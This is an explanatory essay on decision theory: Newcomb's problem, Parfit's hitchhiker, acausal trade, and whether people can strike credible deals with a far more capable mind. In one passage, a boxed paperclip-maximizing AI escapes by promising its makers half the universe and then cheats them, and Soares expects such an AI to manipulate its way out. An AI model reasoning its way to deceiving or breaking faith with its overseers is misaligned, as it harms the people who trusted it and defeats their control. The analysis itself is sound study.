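# Bargaining across time through simulation: whether a predictor's model of an agent can carry a deal

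## What does it mean to bargain with someone who acted before you?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of the field deals with choices that shape the future, but a smaller part deals with cases in which someone has already forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast. Some decision theorists conclude from such cases that two parties can strike a deal if one can predict the other, even when they can never exchange a message because one acts before the other exists. A further question is whether an ordinary forecast is enough, or whether the earlier party must simulate the later one by working through its decision procedure step by step.

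A bargain is an exchange in which each party's action depends on what the other does or would do. One party usually has to act first, as when a builder starts work before the client has paid in full. Contracts, courts and reputations make that risk acceptable. Without them, the earlier party has only a forecast of what the later party will do. A party that makes such a forecast and acts on it is called a predictor, and a very reliable predictor is usually called "Omega".

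### Newcomb's problem

The discussion starts from a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb and first published in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, and has since gone away.

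How good does the predictor have to be before one-boxing looks better? Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Then the average winnings of each group are:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

The two are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. If the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, barely better than a coin flip, people who take one box end up richer on average. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assumes 99% accuracy, at which one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

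The assumption that p is the same for both groups matters because one-boxers do better on average only if they find the million more often than two-boxers do, by more than 0.1 percentage points. If 99 people in 100 take one box, a predictor who fills the box for everyone is right 99% of the time, yet two-boxers lose nothing by taking both.

Four theories give advice on the puzzle. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. The opaque box is already full or empty, so its contents count as fixed. Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) gives an example where the agent thinks the box has a 1% chance of being full, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing worth $11,000. Two-boxing has the same $1,000 advantage at any other probability, so CDT recommends it. A friend who could see inside the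 opaque box would also always advise taking both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only one box indicates that the million is probably there, so EDT recommends it whenever the forecast's accuracy exceeds the threshold above.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure. A good predictor has a model of the procedure, so if the procedure outputs "one box", the model very probably did too, in which case the million is in the box. FDT is one of the logical decision theories (LDT).

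Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, recommends that an agent keep following the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Before the predictor acts, a policy of one-boxing looks best, so a UDT agent takes one box. UDT is close to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that, like UDT, selects whole policies, and they think this makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

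Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey that Carlsmith cites, 31% chose two boxes, 21% chose one, and the rest answered "other". In a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Newcomb's problem is only partly a bargain, because the predictor gains nothing from either choice. In the second standard case, the predictor also has something to gain. That case descends from a story in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a motorist stranded in a desert at midnight offers a stranger a reward payable at home, but cannot lie convincingly.

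In the usual retelling, a person is dying in the desert when a driver pulls up. Both are wholly selfish. The driver will take the person to the city only in return for $1,000, which the person can get from a cash machine there. The driver cannot force the person to pay, but is an expert at reading faces. The driver asks whether the person will pay, watches their face as they answer, and drives off alone if they seem to be lying. Yudkowsky and Soares put the driver's accuracy at 99% and the cost of dying at $1,000,000.

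On those figures, a person who would pay loses $1,000 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the driver reads their face correctly and $1,000,000 in the other, an average of $10,990. A person who would not pay loses $990,000 on average. The later payment therefore matters a great deal to whether the driver gives the lift.

In the desert, the person already has a settled way of deciding what to do in the city. The driver reads it in the person's face and acts on it. Hours later, the same way of deciding leads the person to pay or refuse. The driver responds to the payment in advance by responding to its cause, so nothing runs backwards in time.

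The difficulty arises in the city, after the lift is over. Paying cannot affect whether the driver gave the lift, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT recommends the same, although it recommended one box in Newcomb's problem. The person already knows that the driver gave the lift, so paying would only be evidence of being $1,000 poorer. A CDT or EDT agent who foresees this cannot honestly say "I will pay", and the driver leaves without them. FDT recommends paying because the person decides in the city using the same procedure that the driver read in the desert. UDT recommends paying because "pay if rescued" was the best policy before the rescue.

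### Causing, being forecast, and merely correlating

Three relations between a present choice and a past event are easy to confuse. One is causation. The University of Notre Dame's lecture notes *Newcomb's problem* point out that if a present choice could cause the box to have been filled, every theory, including CDT, would recommend taking one box. FDT does not depend on such causation, and its proponents say explicitly that no signal passes from the choice to the forecast.

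The relation is different when the one who acted first did so by predicting the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if you imagine one giving a different answer to the same sum, you should imagine the other giving that answer too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, and it weakens as the predictor's model becomes less accurate.

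When two things are merely correlated, changing one would not change the other. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, making the Paris one green would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. The textbook case is a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Simple versions of EDT recommend not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, because the lesion does not involve any prediction of the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lesion case is contrived and that defenders of EDT have a fair answer to it.

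In one case, an honest predictor knows whether a house has termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. The predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is clean and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner will refuse. Once the letter arrives, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends paying, because paying would show that there are no termites. Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) both recommend refusing, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. What the owner would do affects only whether the predictor sends the letter. So even when a forecast is perfect, the person who acts later can influence only what the forecaster decides, not other facts that correlate with the forecast.

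The cases also differ in who moves first and what each party knows. The table includes a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor fills the second box if it expects that the chooser, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind.

| Case | Who acts first, and on what | What the later party knows when choosing | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
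| Newcomb's problem | The predictor, on a forecast | That a forecast exists, but not what it was | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | The predictor, on a forecast | That the million is there | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | The driver, on a reading of the face | That the driver gave the lift | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Termite letter | The predictor, on a forecast and knowledge of the house | That the letter came, but not whether there are termites | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

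In every row, the party who acts first is the skilled forecaster, and the later party only has to choose. In deals between people and far more capable minds, the poorer forecaster may have to act first.

### Commitment, and an objection to acting as if one had made one

A commitment fixes one's future choice or policy so that later reasoning does not change it, and it can do this by making a person worse at reasoning. In an example from Parfit, a robber enters a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer move him. Parfit argues that taking the drug is rational, though what the man does under its influence is not. On this view, a selfish person in the desert has good reason to become someone who pays, even though paying can still be irrational when the time comes.

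A CDT agent offered a binding contract in the desert, or before Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast, would sign it, because signing causes the agent to get the lift or the million. But as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out, a CDT agent who resolves today to take one box will apply the resolution only to forecasts made after it. A resolution cannot cause an earlier forecast, even one that took the resolution into account. So an agent who comes into existence after the other party has acted never has a chance to make a commitment of this causal kind that would help.

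Under FDT and UDT, an agent needs no contract because it acts as it would have committed to act. Carlsmith is drawn to something like this, but finds it very unclear which earlier standpoint the agent should judge from and how much of its present knowledge it should ignore.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the advice is wrong. Suppose a blackmailer can ruin someone, and a single payment of $1 will prevent it. The victim is certain never to face such a situation again, so refusing would deter nobody. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom attract blackmailers. Schwarz finds this irrelevant because the blackmail has already happened and the victim can no longer avoid it. The same goes for the hitchhiker in the city, who is already safe. He also disputes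 the claim that FDT agents do better. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent both already face the blackmailer's demand, or both see the full box, the CDT agent ends up better off. FDT agents do better only if one also counts which situations each kind of agent tends to end up in.

Yudkowsky and Soares answered in the paper that one should count exactly that. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full will see them full only 1 time in 100. Their theory also does not recommend refusing blackmail in every case. If the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000, refusing is better only if the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers less than once in a thousand times. A LessWrong reader later argued against Schwarz that in some problems the outcome depends on what one would do in a situation that never arises. Schwarz replied that he understood the claim but had found no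 argument that it bears on rational choice.

Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. The remaining disagreement is about the standard for judging a decision theory, and he says he cannot prove his own standard correct. His technical complaint is harder to set aside. FDT requires the agent to suppose that a fixed procedure gives an output it logically cannot give, and nobody has a worked-out method for reasoning from such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT.

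The driver wants to know who will pay, so whether paying is rational doesn't matter to them. Schwarz notes that a CDT agent with pride, or with some care for other people, will refuse blackmail and cooperate without any new theory of choice. By the same reasoning, a hitchhiker who minds breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 will pay, and an expert driver will predict this. The bargain needs a later party who will keep their side and an earlier party who can tell that they will.

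### Acausal trade

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who, unlike the driver and the hitchhiker, never meet and cannot affect or signal to each other. It depends on each party's reasoning about the other. According to the LessWrong reference entry, they may not even have direct evidence of each other's existence. In the entry's toy example, one agent values time most, the other values space most, and each may find itself in a universe rich in what the other values most. If each would run the other's program in such a universe, both can expect more of what they value than if neither did.

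Such a deal has to work without reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Each agent must think it likely enough that a suitable partner exists, and must predict that partner well. The weaker agent must also be able to offer something the stronger one wants. A partner might still plan to cheat at the last moment. According to the entry, a sufficiently intelligent trader would have predicted the cheating and withheld its own side of the deal, but this safeguard is only as reliable as the trader's prediction.

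Acausal trade, as described on LessWrong, includes cases where one agent exists in the other's future. Prediction is harder for the earlier agent in these cases. It has to predict a particular agent that does not yet exist, so it cannot observe that agent or check its track record, whereas the later agent may be able to look up what the earlier one did.

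## Why would a deal with the past require being present in its simulation?

A sceptical argument about deals with the past comes from a LessWrong discussion under a post by Charlie Steiner, who then wrote as Manfred. It assumes that Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, simulates the chooser before they arrive and fills the box or leaves it empty according to the result. On this view, the chooser's reasoning has already happened once, inside Omega, and helped determine Omega's decision, which is why taking one box makes sense.

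Suppose the roles are reversed, so that a human fills two transparent boxes and Omega chooses which to take. The human always puts $1,000 in the first box, and adds $1,000,000 to the second only if they expect Omega to leave the $1,000 behind. They can read and think about Omega but cannot simulate it, so nothing in their head works through Omega's decision. If Omega finds both boxes full, the human would have had the same thoughts and filled the boxes the same way even if Omega were the kind of agent that takes both. Leaving the $1,000 would gain Omega nothing, so it takes both boxes.

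A human who follows this reasoning will leave the second box empty. Omega then collects $1,000, although it would gladly have given that up for $1,000,000 if the human had had a way to trust it. If another human fills the box on the theory that very clever agents leave the $1,000, Omega takes both boxes, because this human would have filled the box for any clever agent, whatever that agent was going to do. The theory then turns out false. If the human can't tell one Omega from another, the only prediction that stays true once Omega responds to it is that Omega will take both boxes.

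### The argument in steps

The argument, set out as premises below, concerns a later party that cares only about its own gain, since one that minds breaking promises may keep its word anyway.

1. A later party has a reason to keep its side of a deal only if keeping it makes a difference to what the earlier party did.
2. A choice cannot cause anything earlier than itself. It can make a difference to an earlier act only if something at the earlier time already worked out what the choice would be, and the earlier party acted on the answer.
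3. Only a simulation of the later party, run by the earlier party, can work out that answer.
4. A human cannot run a simulation of a far more capable mind.
5. Therefore nothing such a mind chooses makes a difference to what a human did before it, and it has no reason to keep its side of a deal with that human.

The argument is aimed at people who accept functional decision theory (FDT) or a relative of it and expect deals with the past to follow. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) do not need it, because they already think a later party should ignore what it can no longer cause. Its intended audience already accepts the first two premises, which restate how FDT explains one-boxing. The claim that a human cannot run a far more capable mind step by step is also hard to dispute, taken literally, since a human who could do so would in effect be that capable.

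The argument therefore depends on premise 3, that only a simulation will do. If an earlier party has an easier way to find out what a later one will choose, the human's inability to simulate Omega does not rule out a deal.

### Simulation is neither necessary nor sufficient

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem does not mention simulation. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega has "predicted" the choice, and the evidence of its skill is that all 100 of its past forecasts were correct. Omega could have achieved that record by simulating people, but also by using a good psychological theory or a brain scan that detects one telling feature.

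Parfit's hitchhiker is a more direct counterexample. The driver predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay by reading the hitchhiker's face, without running a copy of anyone's mind. If a later party's choice could matter only when that party was present in a simulation, the hitchhiker would have no reason to pay this driver. But FDT recommends paying regardless of how the driver makes the prediction.

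A defender of the argument could reply that the driver does, in a loose sense, simulate the hitchhiker. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the FDT paper, says something close to this in a reply to Carlsmith. He distinguishes a whole person from the small part of them that makes a decision. A predictor may have no idea what someone would draw on a whiteboard, because the drawing depends on their memories, their mood and much else, but still easily tell whether they will take one box. Soares counts the small part as having run inside the predictor when the predictor reasons accurately about its result. He also holds that the decision procedure influences only what comes after the earliest place where it runs, which keeps a version of the presence requirement.

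Soares illustrates the point with arithmetic. One person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, someone else checks whether 1331 is prime, a longer calculation that includes the same division. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet. The result of the shared division determined the bet and also helps determine whether 1331 is prime. Similarly, a predictor needs to get only one step of a person's thinking right and can be ignorant of the rest.

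This reply saves premise 3 by broadening "simulation" to include any accurate reasoning about a decision. It is then true almost by definition that the earlier party must simulate the later one. But the claim that humans cannot simulate a far more capable mind must then mean that they cannot work out even one of its choices by any method, which is a much stronger claim. *Acausal normalcy*, for one, holds that two parties can write arguments or proofs about each other with far less computation than nested simulations require.

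Simulation is not sufficient either. A predictor could run a perfect copy of the chooser, write down the result, and then fill the box regardless. The chooser would be fully present in the simulation, but their choice would make no difference to the money. An earlier party has to both find out what the chooser would do and act on it.

### Sensitivity

Soares defends a weaker requirement that avoids both problems. He asks only that the earlier party's action depend on the later party's choice. If this particular later party were going to choose differently, the earlier party would have acted differently, or at least been less likely to act as it did. The earlier party could meet this requirement by simulating the later party, but also by reading their face.

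His first illustration is a variant of Newcomb's problem that replaces Omega with another predictor, Omicron. Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another. It truthfully tells the chooser that it has already decided whether to fill the first box. It doesn't mention a forecast because its decision didn't depend on one. An agent following a logical decision theory (LDT) such as FDT takes both boxes, which surprises people who have learned that such agents take one. The same reasoning leads to both choices. The agent takes one box from Omega because that choice goes with a full box, but Omicron's box is full either way, so taking both is worth $1,000 more.

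Soares makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. In Schwarz's version, which uses typical figures, two prisoners get 5 years each if both confess and 1 year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 10 years. An LDT agent stays silent when its partner can tell what it will do and will stay silent only if the agent does. But if the partner is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the rock "stays silent" whatever the agent does, so the agent confesses and goes free. A person who trusts others without being able to tell who deserves it is in the same position as the rock.

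Soares allows one exception. Suppose 10% of the partners an agent might meet are rocks. The other 90% can tell how the agent behaves, and they cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. Under Schwarz's prison sentences, an agent that stays silent with everyone always gets 1 year. An agent that confesses to everyone goes free when it meets a rock and gets 5 years otherwise, an average of 4.5 years. Confessing only to rocks raises the average to 9 years, because the other partners punish it by confessing. So the agent should cooperate with the rock, even though the rock cannot respond.

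On these figures, cooperating with everyone is better whenever the watchful partners make up more than a fifth of all partners, because one-fifth of 5 years is 1 year. That threshold would change with the prison sentences, and Soares adds that partners count by how much they have to offer, not by number. In the case he cares about, the rock is humanity, and half of the reachable universe is at stake in how it is treated. He doubts that many other parties would object to mistreating a rock, or that those who did could offer enough to outweigh that much. He is guessing about who else exists and what they want, and he has no way to measure it.

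The case concerns an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Its makers have it locked in a box and are thinking of releasing it in exchange for its promise to give them half the universe. Soares thinks such an AI would really manipulate its way out, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument. The makers do not fully understand how the AI works. They guess it has a 50% chance of keeping the promise, which gives them 25% of the universe on average. They prefer those odds to their chances with the next AI, so they let it out. Much later, the AI considers whether its makers would have acted differently if it were going to cheat them. They would not have, because it looked the same to them as many AIs that would cheat. The AI therefore cheats, because that leaves it with twice as many paperclips.

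The makers are placing a base-rate bet. They trust a party because enough parties that look like it keep their word, without telling this one apart from the rest. This can work if many of those parties keep promises for some other reason, such as caring about the people they deal with. It fails if they are all selfish agents of the kind Soares describes, because each will notice that the makers would have trusted it anyway. The makers' 50% would then be wrong, and the true figure would be close to zero.

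### How much sensitivity a deal needs

Soares puts his requirement in words. The arithmetic below is an addition to his argument and does not come from him.

Let b be what a later party gains if the earlier party trusts it, and let c be what it costs to keep its word afterwards. Let t1 be the chance that the earlier party trusts it if it would keep its word, and t0 the chance that the earlier party trusts it if it would not. A party that gets no trust gains nothing. The average results are then:

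- Keep one's word: t1 × (b − c)
- Break it: t0 × b

Keeping one's word is better only if t1(b − c) > t0·b. Dividing both sides by t0 and by (b − c), which is allowed if t0 is above zero and keeping the deal costs less than it brings in, gives

t1/t0 > b/(b − c).

For a party that promises to hand over half of its gain, b = 1 and c = 1/2, so the right-hand side is 2. Keeping the deal is therefore better only if the earlier party is more than twice as likely to trust a party that would keep its word as one that would cheat. Suppose the earlier party trusts 90% of those who would keep their word and 50% of those who would cheat. That is a useful level of skill, but keeping the deal is worth 0.45 and cheating is worth 0.5. If the earlier party trusted only 40% of those who would cheat, keeping the deal would be better.

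When t1 and t0 are equal, an agent never gains by keeping its word, however little it gives up to do so. The condition becomes b − c > b, which is false for any c above zero. This applies to Omicron, the lone cooperate-rock and the makers of the paperclip AI.

How demanding the condition is depends heavily on how much the later party must give up. The last column of the table assumes that the earlier party makes both kinds of mistake equally often, so t0 = 1 − t1.

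| Share of the gain that the later party must hand over | How many times likelier trust must be if it would keep its word | Accuracy the earlier party must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 50.03% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 52.6% |
| 50% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 90.9% |
| 99% | 100 | 99.0% |

The top row is the swapped Newcomb game. Omega gains $1,000,000 if the human fills the second box, and leaving the first box alone costs it $1,000. Suppose the human would fill the second box 50% of the time for an Omega that was going to take both boxes, and 50.15% of the time for one that was going to leave the first. Omega would then average about $500 more by leaving it. So the original argument requires the human's action to be almost completely independent of Omega's choice. That may well be true of a human facing an unfathomable mind, but it is a much stronger claim than that the human forecasts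 badly. A slight ability to tell honest minds from dishonest ones would not, however, be enough to support a deal for half the universe.

However, no price is low enough if t1 is smaller than t0, meaning that the earlier party is more likely to trust a cheat than an honest party. This may happen if cheats put more effort into appearing honest.

The two chances must also describe the same later party under its two possible choices. Suppose AIs from one laboratory keep their promises more often than AIs from another, so people trust the first laboratory's AIs more. Across all AIs, those that keep their word will then be trusted more than those that don't. But an AI from the trusted laboratory would be trusted even if it were about to cheat, since people look only at where it came from. For an FDT agent, t1 and t0 are equal here because its choice doesn't affect that trust, just as deciding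 to pay the termite predictor doesn't rid a house of termites. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) might give the correlation some weight, but only if it did not already know which laboratory had built it.

### Is the past different from a distant place?

The LessWrong reference entry *Acausal trade* treats separation in time as one of several reasons two agents may be unable to interact. One may live in the other's future, they may be too far apart for light to travel between them, or they may be in separate branches of a quantum multiverse.

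Time usually matters because it affects what the parties know. Two agents in distant galaxies each choose without knowing what the other has done, but when one acts centuries before the other, the later agent often knows the earlier one's move. This matters a great deal under EDT. Schwarz describes a prisoner whose partner is her clone. If she doesn't know what the clone has done, under EDT she should stay silent, because her silence would be evidence that the clone stays silent too. If she has already read a transcript showing that the clone stayed silent, her choice gives her no further evidence about the clone's, and under EDT she should confess and go free. It makes no difference whether the clone chose an hour ago in the next room or on another planet. Under CDT, which Schwarz defends, she should confess whether or not she has seen the transcript.

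An EDT agent treats an earlier move like one made far away, as long as it hasn't seen that move. This is why it takes one box in Newcomb's problem but two when the boxes are transparent, even though Omega acts equally early in both cases.

The later party's knowledge of the earlier move also makes the earlier party's task harder. Two clones in the same position can each expect the other to reason as they do. The earlier party cannot rely on this, because the later party already has what it wanted and is deciding whether to give anything in return. The earlier party has to predict how the later one will respond to knowing that it was trusted, without ever being in that situation itself.

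A later party might get around this by committing itself before it learns what happened. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers the suggestion that an EDT agent would do so, since it can see that its usual approach will cost it the million. For this to work, the agent must understand the whole situation and have a chance to commit before it sees inside the boxes. An AI that learned human history during training would be unlikely to meet these conditions, because by the time it could think about a deal with people of the past, it would probably know what they had done.

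A CDT agent faces a different limit, because it honors a commitment only towards forecasts that the commitment could have influenced. This rules out forecasts made a century earlier, as well as forecasts made today in a galaxy that no signal from the agent will ever reach. So even for a CDT agent, the past has no special status.

### What an updateless agent does with its knowledge

Once the later party knows that it was trusted, its choice seems too late to affect the chances t1 and t0. It now gets b − c if it keeps its word and b if it doesn't. This is why, by default, an agent that already exists sees following through on past decisions as a waste of resources, as *Roko's basilisk*, a reference entry on a thought experiment about a threatening future AI, points out.

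An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) keeps to the policy that looked best before it learned its situation. Suppose it promised half of its gain to someone who trusts 90% of honest parties and 10% of cheats. In advance, keeping its word was worth 0.45 of the gain and cheating was worth 0.1. It therefore hands over the half, even though it already has the whole gain and nobody can take it back. If it had dealt with someone who trusts everyone half the time, keeping its word would have been worth 0.25 and cheating 0.5, so it would cheat.

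The later party may not know in advance whether the earlier one was a skilled judge or only guessing. If it can find out afterwards, its best policy is to keep its word to skilled judges and cheat guessers. Skilled judges still trust it, because it keeps its word to them, and the guessers' trust doesn't depend on its policy. The main exception is Soares's, where other parties with enough to offer care about how it treats guessers. So a human cannot hope to benefit just because a future agent is updateless. The human would also have to be a skilled judge, or the agent would have to remain unsure whether they were one.

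The philosopher William MacAskill objects that an updateless agent that keeps its word passes up a sure gain. In Soares's version of the hitchhiker story, the fare is $10,000, and a hitchhiker standing at the cash machine could keep all of it by refusing to pay. Soares replies that this can't happen if the driver was accurate, because accurate drivers take only people who will pay. On his account, a hitchhiker who imagines refusing should imagine having died in the desert, even though they remember the ride.

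Soares compares this to a puzzle in which someone is offered a cookie or a bonk on the head, and is described as going to choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would contradict the description, so the puzzle leaves out what would happen if they took it. To decide whether to take it, they would need to know where they would end up if they made the description false. The hitchhiker would end up in the desert by doing so.

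Soares splits the problem of a sometimes-wrong driver into two cases. If the driver was wrong, everyone agrees that the hitchhiker should keep the money. If the driver was right, a hitchhiker who refuses to pay is left in the desert. He believes he can prove that CDT, EDT and LDT combine the two cases the same way, so that any disagreement between them must already appear with a perfect predictor. He has not had the proof checked.

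A CDT agent still has a reply after this splitting. In the city, the hitchhiker knows that the driver predicted payment, and refusing would make that prediction wrong. Treating the driver's accuracy as fixed while deciding what to do therefore assumes FDT's answer. Carlsmith raised a related worry, that it may be false that refusing would put the hitchhiker back in the desert. Soares accepted this as a fair objection, though he still denies that he is recommending a sure loss. The disagreement is about what would happen if the hitchhiker refused, and no experiment could show that directly, because each hitchhiker either pays or doesn't.

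The Bomb case is an extreme test of the updateless answer. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Omega forecast that the chooser would take the right of two boxes, so it put a bomb in the left one. The chooser knows that the bomb is there and that taking the left box means slowly burning to death, while taking the right box only means some cleaning. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the chooser is the last person in the universe, so no other agent will predict them again. FDT recommends the left box because, if the chooser's procedure gave the answer "left", Omega would have forecast that and not placed the bomb.

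Taking the left box is easy to defend as a policy chosen in advance. Someone who commits to it before Omega makes its forecast avoids the cleaning every time and burns once in a trillion trillion cases. The choice is much harder to accept when someone never made that commitment and is looking at the bomb. The stated error rate may explain part of the discomfort. A person disposed to take the left box who still finds a bomb in it has strong evidence that Omega is far less reliable than they were told, so the other box may be the better choice even for an FDT agent. The example rules this out by stipulating that the chooser knows the error rate, but nobody would have that certainty in practice.

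A later party that owes something to the past is in much the same position as the chooser in Bomb, though it has less to lose. It knows what the earlier party did, and it may never deal with anyone like them again. If it finds FDT's verdict in Bomb absurd, it may well keep the money for the same reason. An earlier party therefore has to predict both what the later one will want and which decision theory it will follow.

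## Can a person predict a far more capable mind well enough to deal with it?

In the LessWrong discussion under Steiner's post, the sceptic compares the human's task to beating Omega at rock-paper-scissors. A human who must fill the boxes before Omega chooses can think hard about Omega and conclude that it will take one box, but Omega can then take both, and the human has been fooled. The human may start again from a cleverer premise, but whenever they conclude that Omega will take one box, it can still take both.

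In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects rock throws paper, and an opponent who expects paper throws scissors. A person who can reason only a few steps ahead in this way will lose to an opponent who can reason one step further.

But a person playing rock-paper-scissors can roll a die to choose each throw and break even on average against any opponent, however clever. Randomizing doesn't protect the human this way in the box game. If the human fills the second box with probability q regardless of what Omega will do, Omega expects q × $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 more from taking both, so it takes both at every value of q.

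The players' interests also differ between the two games. In rock-paper-scissors, one player's win is the other's loss, so Omega wants to be unpredictable. In the box game, Omega would be $999,000 richer if the human could foresee that it would leave the $1,000 behind, so it has a reason to help the human predict it. But an Omega that plans to take both boxes has a reason to offer what looks like the same help.

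### What a person needs to know

Another participant replied that people make deals without simulating each other. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The proposer needs to know only what the options are and how the other player chooses between them to make a sensible offer.

This is a good answer to the claim that only simulation will work, but the ultimatum game is easier than the box game. Even a selfish player has a reason to accept an offer, because it is paid for accepting. In a deal with the past, the later party has already received its benefit when it has to act, so it lacks that incentive.

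Economists study that harder situation with the trust game. In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995), Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe gave each sender $10 and let them send any part of it to an anonymous stranger. They tripled what was sent, and the stranger decided how much to return. A purely selfish stranger would return nothing. Senders knew nothing about the particular stranger and relied on how people in general behave. On average, they nearly broke even, sending $5.16 and getting $4.66 back.

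Many people dislike taking advantage of someone who trusted them. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI probably would not share this dislike. They say keeping promises helped our ancestors by earning them a reputation, and a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than one that switches on only when reputation is at stake. They think AI training, which makes many small adjustments to a network, is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. This is a forecast with no experiment behind it. They add that human honor often gives way when one side becomes much stronger, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist. They accept that weaker AIs trained to talk like honorable people may keep deals, but expect the habit to fail in a superintelligence.

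In a related dispute from the early years of these discussions, Wei Dai argued that clever players can lose because duller opponents expect them to defect, meaning to betray their partner. Yudkowsky answered that clever players would foresee this and make cooperation the clever choice, which the duller players would then predict. Some fifteen years later, Dai pointed out that this seemed to imply that people could safely cooperate with an AI they did not control. Yudkowsky replied that by a "dumb player" he had meant one that could still simulate the others faithfully, which a human could not do. Dai then quoted passages from the old thread that seemed to be about a human player. Whatever Yudkowsky originally meant, he now holds that the clever player has a reason to cooperate only if the duller one can model it.

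### Predicting an outcome without predicting the moves

A person may know how another mind chooses without being able to predict what it will do. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge observed that an author cannot write a realistic character who is much cleverer than the author. Yudkowsky developed this into what he calls Vinge's principle, that the designer of an agent must usually approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will choose.

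His usual example is chess. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players and could not predict its every move. They could still predict that it would beat almost anyone, because they knew its goal and how well it searched for ways to reach it.

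A person can predict another mind's choice without simulating it if they know its goals, can list its options and can see that one option serves those goals best. For example, a person can predict that Omega would choose $1,000,000 over $10.

Suppose a person applies this method to a deal with the past, knowing only that Omega is selfish and follows FDT. Both facts hold whether Omega keeps the deal or cheats, so a forecast based on them can't depend on which it does. Omega will therefore cheat. The person can correctly predict this in advance, and should refuse the deal.

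The more capable party's goals give a person more reason to expect it to keep a deal if the deal is arranged so that keeping it serves those goals. That party might do its part before the human acts, leave a deposit, or expect to need the human again. These ordinary ways of making a promise credible are unavailable when the later party can no longer gain or lose anything through the earlier one.

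Goals are a poor guide to particular moves when surprise is an advantage. This is true in contests such as chess and war, where a predictable player is easy to beat, and wherever the more capable side can find options the other side has not thought of. The LessWrong reply assumes that the person knows the options. The rules of a two-box game guarantee this, but nothing guarantees it for a person facing a far more capable mind in the real world. Soares insists that a boxed AI would manipulate its way out before any bargaining started, but he is predicting only the outcome and does not claim to know the moves.

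### How far ahead people reason

Experiments suggest that people seldom follow a chain of "they think that I think" for long. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel asked people to pick a number from 0 to 100 and gave a prize to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others have all worked this out, the best guess is about 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0. The average first guess was about 37, many guesses were near 33 and 22, and hardly anyone chose 0.

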